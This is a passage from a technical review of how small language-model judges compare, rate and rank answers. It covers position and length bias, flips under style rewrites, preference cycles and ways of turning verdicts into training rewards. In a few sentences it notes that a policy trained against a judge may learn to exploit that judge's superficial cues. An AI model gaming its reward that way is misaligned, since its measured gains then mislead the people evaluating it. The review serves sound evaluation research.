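| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 21.9% | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |

In the remaining cases, the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders. The figures for the three small judges also leave out 35% to 45% of comparisons, because the judge gave no readable verdict in at least one order.

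This test was hard for small models because they had to give five verdicts in one reply, sometimes in Hindi or Yoruba. Unfamiliar languages don't seem to be the main problem, though, since the average bias across all 12 judges was stronger in English than in either of those.

Brocai and Becker asked for only one verdict at a time, and most of their small judges were much steadier. The next table also shows how closely each judge's final ranking matched the human one, measured by Spearman's correlation.

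| Judge | Same verdict after swap, school texts / essays | Correlation with human ranking, school texts / essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3, 3 billion | 79% / 78% | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Ministral-3, 14 billion | 84% / 83% | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 22% / 34% | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 76% / 84% | 0.83 / 0.74 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as its size here. Ministral-3-3B was far more consistent than the slightly larger Gemma-3-4B and nearly as consistent as Ministral-3-14B. In older tests by Liusie and colleagues, the larger FlanT5 model was more biased than the smaller one.

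Gemma-3-4B changed most of its verdicts but still produced a reasonable ranking, because most of the changes were on close pairs. For school texts, it kept its verdict on 9% of pairs in the quarter that people had rated most alike and on 46% in the quarter they had rated furthest apart. In the Bradley–Terry model, when two texts' strengths differ by 0.2, the better text should win only 55% of the time, so a wrong verdict barely affects the ranking. When they differ by 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict distorts the ranking much more.

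Brocai and Becker therefore argue that the overall rate of changed verdicts is a poor way to choose a judge. Across their 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For all pairs together, the correlation was 0.56, which could be chance with so few results. This is reassuring for ranking a varied set of texts, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the judge compares answers from the same policy and many are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes position bias as strongest when the difference in quality is small.

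If close pairs cause most reversals, letting the judge declare a tie should help. Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and had the judge reflect on each criterion before giving its verdict. Together, these changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. But this measure counts "equal" in both orders as agreement, so a judge that called every pair equal would score perfectly. The researchers had no human preferences with which to check whether the ties were justified.

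### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. Only one, Qwen 3 8B, was both small and open. The researchers turned off its reasoning and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero.

Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts and the most position bias. When it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again in the same order, its verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992. Its position bias was 0.192, while 18 of the other 20 judges scored below 0.09. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was also both repeatable (0.988) and biased (0.125). High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

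The size of the bias is uncertain because two of the reported figures don't fit together. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the difference between one half and the share of verdicts favoring the first position. A value of 0.192 would mean that one position got 69% of the verdicts. Without ties, that would require the verdict to change in at least 38% of pairs when the order was swapped, but only 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts changed. The figures would fit if 0.192 were the gap between the two positions' shares, about 60% and 40%. Ties could also explain the mismatch.

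Harder questions made position bias worse. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts changed when the order of the answers was reversed, compared with an average of 17.3% for the 17 judges in that part of the study.

Verdicts can also vary from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. The rate was 4% to 6% for the typical question, but above 20% for 28% of questions. At a rate of 14%, two runs on the same pair disagree about 24% of the time.

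The paper describes these as identical repeats, but each run randomized the order of the answers and used a temperature of 1, so the 13.6% includes both position bias and random word choice. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The answers were also deliberately close in quality. Qwen's results suggest that, for a small open judge run at temperature zero, random variation is a minor problem compared with position bias.

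Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote reduces the effect of random variation. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and Yagubyan found that it took about three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. Voting doesn't remove a constant bias. If a judge always favours the answer shown first, 11 votes with the answers in the same order will all share that bias.

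The judges' scores also changed when they rated the same answer again, and this accounted for about 45% of the variation in scores. Repeated scores typically varied by 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. That is more than the average gap between the two answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

Position bias can also arise when a judge rates a single answer, because the rubric lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six open models with 9 to 120 billion parameters for this bias. To counter the bias, it varies the order across ratings so that each score appears equally often in each position, which takes ten ratings per answer on a five-point scale.

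### Do judges prefer longer answers?

Judges often choose the longer answer. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Choosing the longer summary isn't always a mistake, since it may include more of the important facts.

A better test is whether judges favour length more than people do. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on the same pairs, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and judges 64.9%. For overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

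Other experiments add words without adding content, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) did with 15 judges. Obvious filler lowered an answer's chances of winning, but an empty clause that sounded authoritative raised them with several judges, including Llama and Qwen models. The researchers conclude that judges reward apparent substance rather than length itself.

The bias also differs between model families. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges, including a Llama model, favoured answers padded with extra text. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off.

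### What happens when the losing answer gets a new style?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, make the strongest case against comparisons. They tested four open judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 and 72 billion. The main experiment used answers from MT-Bench and had three steps:

1. The judge compared two answers, or rated each one from 1 to 7, to establish which it preferred.
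2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering. Its instructions were to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors.
3. The judge assessed the pair again. If it now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

One question was how many people had boarded a bus. The correct number is 38, but the original answer was 15, and the assertive version called 15 "indisputable".

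A second experiment tested whether judges recognise when two answers are equally good. Each of the 400 prompts contained three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a program checked that the answers followed all three. The researchers then changed the style of one answer and asked the judge to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows the results of both experiments, with flips averaged over the three styles.

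| Judge | Ratings: flips | Comparisons: flips | Ratings: ties on equal answers | Comparisons: ties on equal answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

About 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of ratings, and larger judges did no better than small ones. Position bias is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders. In the formatting test, telling the judges to ignore length didn't solve the problem, and although the prompt allowed ties, the judges rarely chose one. The two 3-billion-parameter judges had the strongest preference for assertive and wordy answers.

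Tripathi and colleagues conclude that comparisons exaggerate small differences and that ratings are more robust. They advise using ratings for tasks with a clear criterion, such as following instructions.

### Are ratings robust or just insensitive?

Robustness counts only if the judge can also detect real differences in quality. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip its verdict and would tie on all pairs of equal quality. It would do better than any real judge on both measures in the table, even though it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

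Suppose the worse answer in each of 100 pairs has a more assertive style. A judge that rates the answers gets 15 pairs right and 5 wrong and ties on 80, so its accuracy is 55% if ties count as half. A judge that compares the answers gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The assertive style misleads the second judge far more often, but that judge is still more accurate, at 65%.

The way the researchers counted flips also favours ratings. If the winning answer has a 6 and a rewrite raises the losing answer from a 5 to a 6, the style has added a whole point, but the result is a tie and doesn't count as a flip. The paper describes the ratings as expected scores, which would almost never tie. Ties on 85% of pairs therefore suggest that the researchers rounded the scores or used the written ones, which would hide small changes.

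Some of the flips in comparisons may have little to do with the particular style. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites had almost identical flip rates (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which would be unlikely for such different styles unless something they share, such as being rewritten by a capable model, caused many of the flips. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have tested this. MT-Bench also has no answer key for most questions, so a flip isn't always an error.

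Tripathi and colleagues ran one test that addresses the objection directly. For each formatting prompt, they created a good answer and three worse ones that broke one, two or all three of the instructions. Before any change of style, judges could usually identify the good answer through either comparisons or ratings, especially when the worse answer broke several instructions. The researchers then made the worse answers more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. In this test, the ratings were robust and still detected real differences.

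But only the two large judges took part, so the result doesn't show that a 3-billion-parameter judge can rate this well. Girrbach and colleagues found frequent ties and near-random ratings in judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is a reason to doubt that it can. Formatting instructions are also unusually easy to check in a single answer, while it is harder to say what an excellent essay should contain without seeing another one.

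A further experiment suggests that even the large judges' ratings could be poor on open-ended questions. The researchers ranked the six models that had written the MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking from comparisons and moved less in the ranking from ratings. But the ratings had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the three lowest before the answers were changed, so the stability of their ranking was not much use.

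Comparisons are at less of a disadvantage in tests with known labels. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, rating beat comparing only where the worse answer was written to look good. Its lead there was about three points, much smaller than one might expect from the difference in flip rates.

Experiments with speech judges point to the same trade-off, in which comparing makes judges more sensitive to differences, whether or not those differences should matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) made recordings louder or added silence to them. When comparing, all the judges preferred a clip that was 6 decibels louder, but this preference often did not show in their ratings. One judge, UniSRM, also clearly rejected the recordings with added silence when comparing, but its ratings hardly changed.

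### Why length bias can look both tiny and large

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and for Qwen 3 8B it was 0.001. But in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, wordy rewrites flipped the verdict in 35% of comparisons.

The two studies tested mostly different models, but this can't fully explain their different results, because both included Llama 3.3 70B and both used answers from MT-Bench. Llama's correlation was 0.001 in one study, and 39% of its comparisons flipped in the other.

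What the researchers changed and measured probably matters more. Norman and colleagues left the answers as they were and checked whether longer ones tended to win. Some answers are long because they are thorough and others because they ramble, so the effects can cancel out. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the same answer in dense, academic prose. Besides adding words, this adds technical vocabulary and an air of expertise, the kind of change that judges rewarded in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. The prompts also differed, and Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single prompt.

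A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is neutral about length, either. If longer answers are better on average, an unbiased judge should choose them more often. A judge whose verdicts show no correlation with length might then be penalising longer answers, or the measure might miss a bias that appears only when the lengths differ greatly, as in the results from Mikhailov and colleagues.

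### Controlling for length

One solution is to make the answers equally long before judging them. Zarei and colleagues asked models for summaries 10% as long as the article, but only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of that target. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model for revision until it was close enough. After the revisions, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons instead of 74%. Winners were then only about one word longer than losers on average, so length probably explains little of the remaining preference.

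Researchers can also correct for length statistically, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model as they do for position. This is harder than correcting for position, because swapping two answers doesn't change their content, but lengthening an answer usually does. If the better answers in a data set are always longer, researchers can't calculate how much of the judge's preference is bias. The correction can also make results worse when a judge doesn't have the expected bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Claude Haiku identified 93% of the best items without the correction and 87% with it.

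Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote of their five best judges was slightly less accurate than the best one alone. When one of the five was wrong, each of the others was also wrong 69% of the time.

### Answers in different languages

The language of an answer can also affect the verdict. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They compared each judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer.

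The one small judge, M-Prometheus-14B, was trained to judge in several languages. It was the most accurate open model in English but did less well in other languages. When the question was in another language, it nearly always leaned towards the answer in that language.

One possible explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. When M-Prometheus-14B chose between English and Chinese answers, the correlation between perplexity and its preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, it was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

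## Can a small judge rank a whole list of answers?

A small judge can often produce a usable ranking if a program combines many of its pairwise verdicts. Asking for the whole ranking in one prompt is simpler, but there is little evidence that small judges do this well. In a test of 13 small models, ranking the whole list did slightly better than comparing answers or rating them, but all three methods did worse on average than picking an answer at random.

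### Combining pairwise verdicts

Suppose a judge compares each pair of four answers, A to D, ten times, five in each order. The table shows how often the answer in each row beat the answer in each column.

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate | Bradley–Terry strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 9 | 80% | 1.11 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 8 | 57% | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 7 | 43% | −0.23 |
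| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 20% | −1.11 |

Each answer's win rate is calculated over its 30 comparisons, and its strength comes from a Bradley–Terry fit. The fit is close here. The gap of 0.88 between A and B means A should beat B 71% of the time, and it won 70%.

When every pair of answers is compared the same number of times, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths always give the same order. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each answer's opponents. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that Bradley–Terry and another way of combining verdicts gave almost identical results with every pair available, and that Bradley–Terry had a small, consistent advantage with only some of the pairs.

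The fit fails if the judge gives only one verdict per pair and one answer wins every time. Raising that answer's strength always makes its wins more probable, so there is no best value. Programs avoid this by penalising extreme strengths or by counting wins instead.

Ties also weaken the fit, which matters for small judges that often change their verdict when the answers swap places. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. But in a simulation with five models, the ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the reference ranking when half the results were ties.

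A program can also fit the model to the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that verdicts often worked as well or better when small judges ranked summaries, even though averaging probabilities usually makes single comparisons more accurate. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the average correlation with human rankings was 0.36 for verdicts and 0.33 for probabilities. The probabilities for different pairs were inconsistent with each other, so their exact values added noise. Llama-3.2-3B's rankings were much worse than the other judges' with either method.

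### What a cycle does to the ranking

Now suppose C beats A in eight of their ten comparisons, instead of losing eight, and everything else stays the same. The judge then usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle.

| | Win rate before | Win rate with cycle | Strength with cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.35 |
| B | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| C | 43% | 63% | 0.46 |
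| D | 20% | 20% | −1.04 |

C now ranks first, ahead of B, although B won six of their ten comparisons. The strengths imply that C should beat A only 53% of the time, but it won 80%.

The effect on training can be large. If GRPO uses the win rates as rewards, the cycle lowers A's advantage from 1.38 to 0.57 and raises C's from −0.31 to 0.76. One reversed pair turns C from an answer that training discourages into the one it encourages most. With a single verdict per pair, A, B and C would each have two wins, and the policy would learn nothing about which was best.

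### How often do judges contradict themselves?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of answers from sets of three models. The researchers showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the three models were.

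Tossing a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the answers apart, so its biases determined its choices. Neither judge is small and open, but the same could happen when a small judge compares answers from a stronger model.

Preferences can also be inconsistent without forming a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If A beats B with probability 0.7 (odds of 7/3) and B beats C with probability 0.6 (odds of 3/2), then A should beat C with odds of 7/2, or a probability of about 0.78. A judge that gives A only 0.55 against C still puts the answers in a consistent order, but its probabilities imply conflicting gaps between them.

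Small judges produced no cycles when Brocai and Becker had them compare school texts and essays. This is partly because the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when the texts swapped places, and a tie can't be part of a full cycle. The contradictions that remained were mostly milder ones, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but the judge preferred A to C. This happened in 4% to 8% of sets of three texts for three of the four small open judges, and in 27% to 29% for Gemma-3-4B. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

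These contradictions did little harm to the final rankings, because they occurred mainly among texts of similar quality. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The rankings were much better when the disagreements were spread evenly than when they fell on pairs that people had ranked far apart. A low rate of contradictions doesn't prove that a ranking is good, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself.

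### Repairing inconsistent verdicts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found cycles in 5.0% of groups of four answers with GPT-5.2 as the judge and in 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such groups. To turn inconsistent verdicts into rewards, their method has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers, and may declare a tie.
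2. A program puts the answers in order. An answer that loses to none of the others still waiting goes to the front, and one that beats none of them goes to the back. If there is no such answer, the one with the most wins minus losses goes next.
3. The program deletes every verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

The method works because a badly wrong verdict tends to contradict several correct ones. If A is the best of four answers and D the worst, a verdict for D over A forms a cycle with the correct verdicts for A over B and B over D. It forms another with the correct verdicts for A over C and C over D. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and independent random errors, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. The deletions were 92% accurate with 12 answers but only 76% accurate with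 eight, and many training groups have fewer than eight.

With few answers, it may be impossible to tell which verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge gives one verdict per pair, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. D ranks last, and A, B and C each have one win and one loss among themselves. The program has to pick one of the three arbitrarily, and that choice determines which verdict it deletes.

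Repeated verdicts can break this deadlock. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge about each pair several times and accepts the results in order, starting with the largest majority and rejecting any that would complete a cycle. In the example, with ten verdicts per pair, the program accepts C over A (8 to 2) and A over B (7 to 3), then rejects B over C (6 to 4). But if the judge prefers C to A because of a bias, the program still accepts that wrong verdict first, because it has the largest majority.

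Repairing the judge's verdicts had only a small benefit in training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The trained model scored 52.9% with repaired verdicts and 51.6% with plain win rates, and results varied by about one point between runs. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle also gave 51.6%, so it may matter which verdict is deleted, but the difference is too small to be sure.

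Telling the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt reduced the share of groups with cycles from 6.7% to 2.3%. It also reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%, possibly because ties counted as errors. With plain win rates as the reward, the policy did slightly better with this cautious prompt (51.6%) than with the more decisive one (50.6%), despite the judge's lower accuracy.

### Does it matter which anchor the judge uses?

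Comparing every answer with one anchor answer takes far fewer verdicts than comparing all pairs, but a single verdict per answer can only sort the answers into winners, losers and ties. Suppose four answers, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D. If the anchor is better than all four, they all lose and the verdicts don't show their order. If the anchor falls between B and C, the verdicts separate A and B from C and D but don't show which of A and B is better.

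Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this effect with 22 models and 750 prompts. Each model served in turn as the anchor for ranking the others. The researchers then compared each ranking with one based on all pairs, using Kendall's tau. They used five judges, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that is slightly too large to count as small. These are the results with the much larger DeepSeek-v3 as the judge:

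| Anchor | Agreement with ranking from all pairs | Agreement with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, middling | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, weak | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3, the strongest | 0.818 | 0.324 |

Mid-ranked models made the best anchors, and the worst was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons didn't help rank the others. Even with the most informative anchor, two models got different results on an average of only 61% of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that with o3 as the anchor, it would take 1,372 prompts to tell two models apart when one is better 55% of the time.

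Inconsistent preferences add to the problem, because two anchors can produce different rankings even if both are of middling quality. Xu and colleagues instead compared every pair of 20 models and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results, which raised Kendall's correlation with the human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also tried a tournament that places each new model by comparing it with opponents of similar strength, much like a binary search. With this method, a new model needs about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20.

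An anchor can also hide contradictions. Ranking answers by their results against an anchor always gives a consistent order, even if the judge would produce a cycle when comparing the answers with each other.

In reinforcement learning, an anchor that starts in the middle of the quality range will become too easy to beat as the policy improves. HIPPO avoids this by generating new anchors throughout training. A fixed set of reference answers would have to be replaced occasionally, or vary enough in quality to remain useful.

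### Do the rankings match true accuracy?

The studies of anchors compare one set of preferences with another. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) uses a firmer standard by testing whether judges' rankings of models match the models' true accuracy. The judges compared models' answers to questions with known solutions, but were not shown those solutions. The study covered five benchmarks, with 10 to 27 models to rank, and five judges. One judge, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and counts as small. The others were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-3-27B and o3.

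The Bradley–Terry rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79 with the true rankings. On four of the five benchmarks, 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

Remeli and Hardt also asked judges to mark each answer as correct or incorrect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the judge was good at answering the questions itself, marking answers one at a time worked about as well as comparing them. A weak judge put 38.2% of model pairs in the wrong order when it marked answers one at a time, and 20% when it compared them.

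In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. In these pairs, repetitive text could lower an answer's probability of being preferred from 0.81 to 0.29, but it had no such effect when only one answer was correct. The verdicts on pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong were still informative, presumably because more accurate models also tend to write better answers.

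This is encouraging for ranking models, but ranking several answers to one question is harder because a judge may give only one or two verdicts on each pair. A policy trained with the judge could also learn to exploit the same superficial cues.

### Asking for the whole order at once

The listwise prompt that Liu and colleagues used labels each answer with a letter and asks for the letters from best to worst, such as "A, C, B, D". A program then turns each position into a reward:

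r = 1 − 2 · pos / (G − 1),

where G is the number of answers and pos is the position, counting from 0 for the best. With four answers, the rewards are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1.

These rewards don't depend on how much the answers differ. Four nearly identical answers get the same rewards as one excellent answer, two average ones and a terrible one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A judge that gives ratings could score four equally good answers the same, and the policy would rightly learn nothing from them. A listwise judge that can't give ties has to put them in an arbitrary order.

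Counting pairwise wins has the same limitation. If there is one verdict per pair and no cycle, four answers always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however much they differ in quality. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' claim that win counts reflect the size of the difference between answers therefore doesn't hold in this case.

The Plackett–Luce model provides a way to learn strengths from many rankings. It treats a ranking as a chain of choices, in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(s), where s is its strength. With the strengths from the first table, exp(s) is about 3.03 for A, 1.26 for B, 0.79 for C and 0.33 for D. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is

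(3.03 / 5.41) × (1.26 / 2.38) × (0.79 / 1.12) ≈ 0.21.

A random order would have a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

A ranking of four answers can also be split into six pairwise results for a Bradley–Terry fit. These results never contain a cycle, but only because the judge had to put the answers in a single order. It might give different verdicts if it saw each pair separately.

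In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used Plackett–Luce to train simulated robot arms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing its task, and a reward model learned from the rankings. On each of three tasks, at least one list length roughly matched or beat learning from pairs. The best Plackett–Luce set-up succeeded 86% of the time on average. But choosing the best of three list lengths after seeing the results favours the listwise method, and longer lists weren't reliably better. The experiment shows that short rankings can be useful for training, but because the judge was a commercial model, it doesn't show that a small judge can produce them.

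### Where small judges fail with lists

Position bias is harder to correct in a list than in a pair. A pair has only two possible orders, so a judge can be run on both, but four answers have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. An alternative to running every order is to rotate the list until each answer has appeared once in every position, which takes only as many calls as there are answers.

A judge may also produce an unusable ranking by leaving out an answer or listing one twice, as in "A, C, A, D". Katkuri and colleagues discarded invalid rankings. In reinforcement learning, discarding a ranking could leave a whole group of answers without a reward.

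In 2023, Qin and colleagues used language models to reorder search results. They found that pairwise prompts worked for mid-sized open models that couldn't handle prompts asking them to rank a whole list. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that, in their work, comparing documents in pairs gave average gains of more than 10% over rating them separately. Researchers later trained models with 7 billion parameters to reorder lists, which closed much of the gap with large models. Small models can therefore learn to rank lists, but deciding which documents match a search is a narrower task than judging the quality of an essay.

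*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on small judges without such training. The researchers tested 13 models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters on 1,313 prompts from RewardBench 2. Each prompt had four answers, and the judge had to pick the best one by rating them, comparing them in pairs or ranking the list. The table shows the average accuracy on four kinds of prompt, with results for six of the larger models.

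| Judge | Rating | Comparing | Listwise ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 17.7% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 29.9% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 24.8% | 22.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.9% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15.5% | 23.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 32.2% | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| All 13 models | 17.3% | 19.7% | 21.0% |

Listwise ranking has the highest average accuracy, but a random pick would be right 25% of the time. Scores far below that suggest that judges often gave no usable verdict, as well as judging badly. OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters was right only 1.7% of the time in comparisons. Output was limited to 512 tokens, which the Qwen3 models may have used up on reasoning before reaching a verdict. Qwen3-8B's listwise accuracy on maths was only 3.6%. Tied ratings may also have counted as errors. The results are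 therefore a poor guide to how these models would perform with a higher token limit and a better way of reading their scores.

In another test, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 judges with 1 to 8 billion parameters chose the best of up to 16 answers from the same model. Rating the answers worked better than comparing them or ranking the whole list, and listwise ranking sometimes chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Each answer could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so a list of 16 could fill nearly 33,000 tokens. The answers were also much more alike than those in the benchmark, which makes the test closer to reinforcement learning.

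There is little other evidence for small listwise judges. Both tests measured only the judge's first choice, so they don't show whether the rest of the order was right. Wang, Brahman and colleagues also used small judges in GRPO training, but their only conventional baseline was ratings because they considered the other formats inapplicable. Other researchers have trained policies on rankings, but mostly with larger judges.

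### Training on rankings

Liu and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of the three formats in training, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a related method, GSPO. WritingBench is a benchmark of writing tasks, scored out of 10.

| Reward | 14B policy: Arena-Hard / WritingBench | 8B policy: Arena-Hard / WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49.1% / 7.95 | 49.2% / 7.65 |
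| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 48.4% / 8.12 | 50.2% / 7.86 |
| Listwise ranking | 49.4% / 8.24 | 50.8% / 8.11 |
| Win rates from pairs | 51.6% / 8.44 | 51.9% / 8.39 |

Listwise ranking did slightly better than rating but worse than comparing pairs. Comparing pairs gave the judge many more chances to assess each answer, which may explain some of its lead. The order was different on the opening questions of MT-Bench, where the 14B policy scored 7.93 when trained on ratings, 7.58 when trained on win rates and 7.33 when trained on listwise rankings.

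A small comparing judge may also be less useful when a program converts its preferences into scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained two judges on the same data, both from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to compare answers in writing and the other to give each answer a number. The comparing judge was much better on two benchmarks. But it lost most of that lead in reinforcement learning when the reward was its probability of preferring an answer to a reference. In their main experiments, rewards based on rankings raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

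*RankBuffer* (2026) combines anchors with short lists, so the judge never has to order a whole group at once. Each prompt starts with four anchors ranked by quality. The judge places each new answer between two anchors, or above or below them all, and then ranks only the answers that fall in the same gap. The program adds some of the policy's answers as new anchors and removes anchors that are no longer useful.

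With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, this method averaged 57.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best method based on ratings. But the same model judged both the training and the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning that judge's preferences. Updating the anchors raised the average by 2.3 points when the first anchors came from an existing collection of answers, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they came from the policy itself.

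The judge can also see all the answers together but score them instead of ranking them, which keeps information about the gaps between them. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method while training a model with 7 billion parameters to explain people's emotions in videos. The judge compared four explanations at a time and scored each from 1 to 10, because scores given separately tended to cluster. The trained model answered 71.9% of questions about intentions and emotions correctly, against 69.2% for the best open model of similar size. But the researchers also introduced new criteria that rewarded attention to faces, gestures and the order of events, so the improvement can't be credited to group scoring alone.

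## How much do size, training and reasoning improve a judge?

On fixed test sets, training on good preference data seems to improve a small judge the most. A reward model with 8 billion parameters can outscore general models many times its size. Reasoning before the verdict adds about 10 percentage points when the judge has no answer key. Size matters most below about 4 billion parameters. Having several small judges vote adds almost nothing.

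### Most of the gain from size comes early

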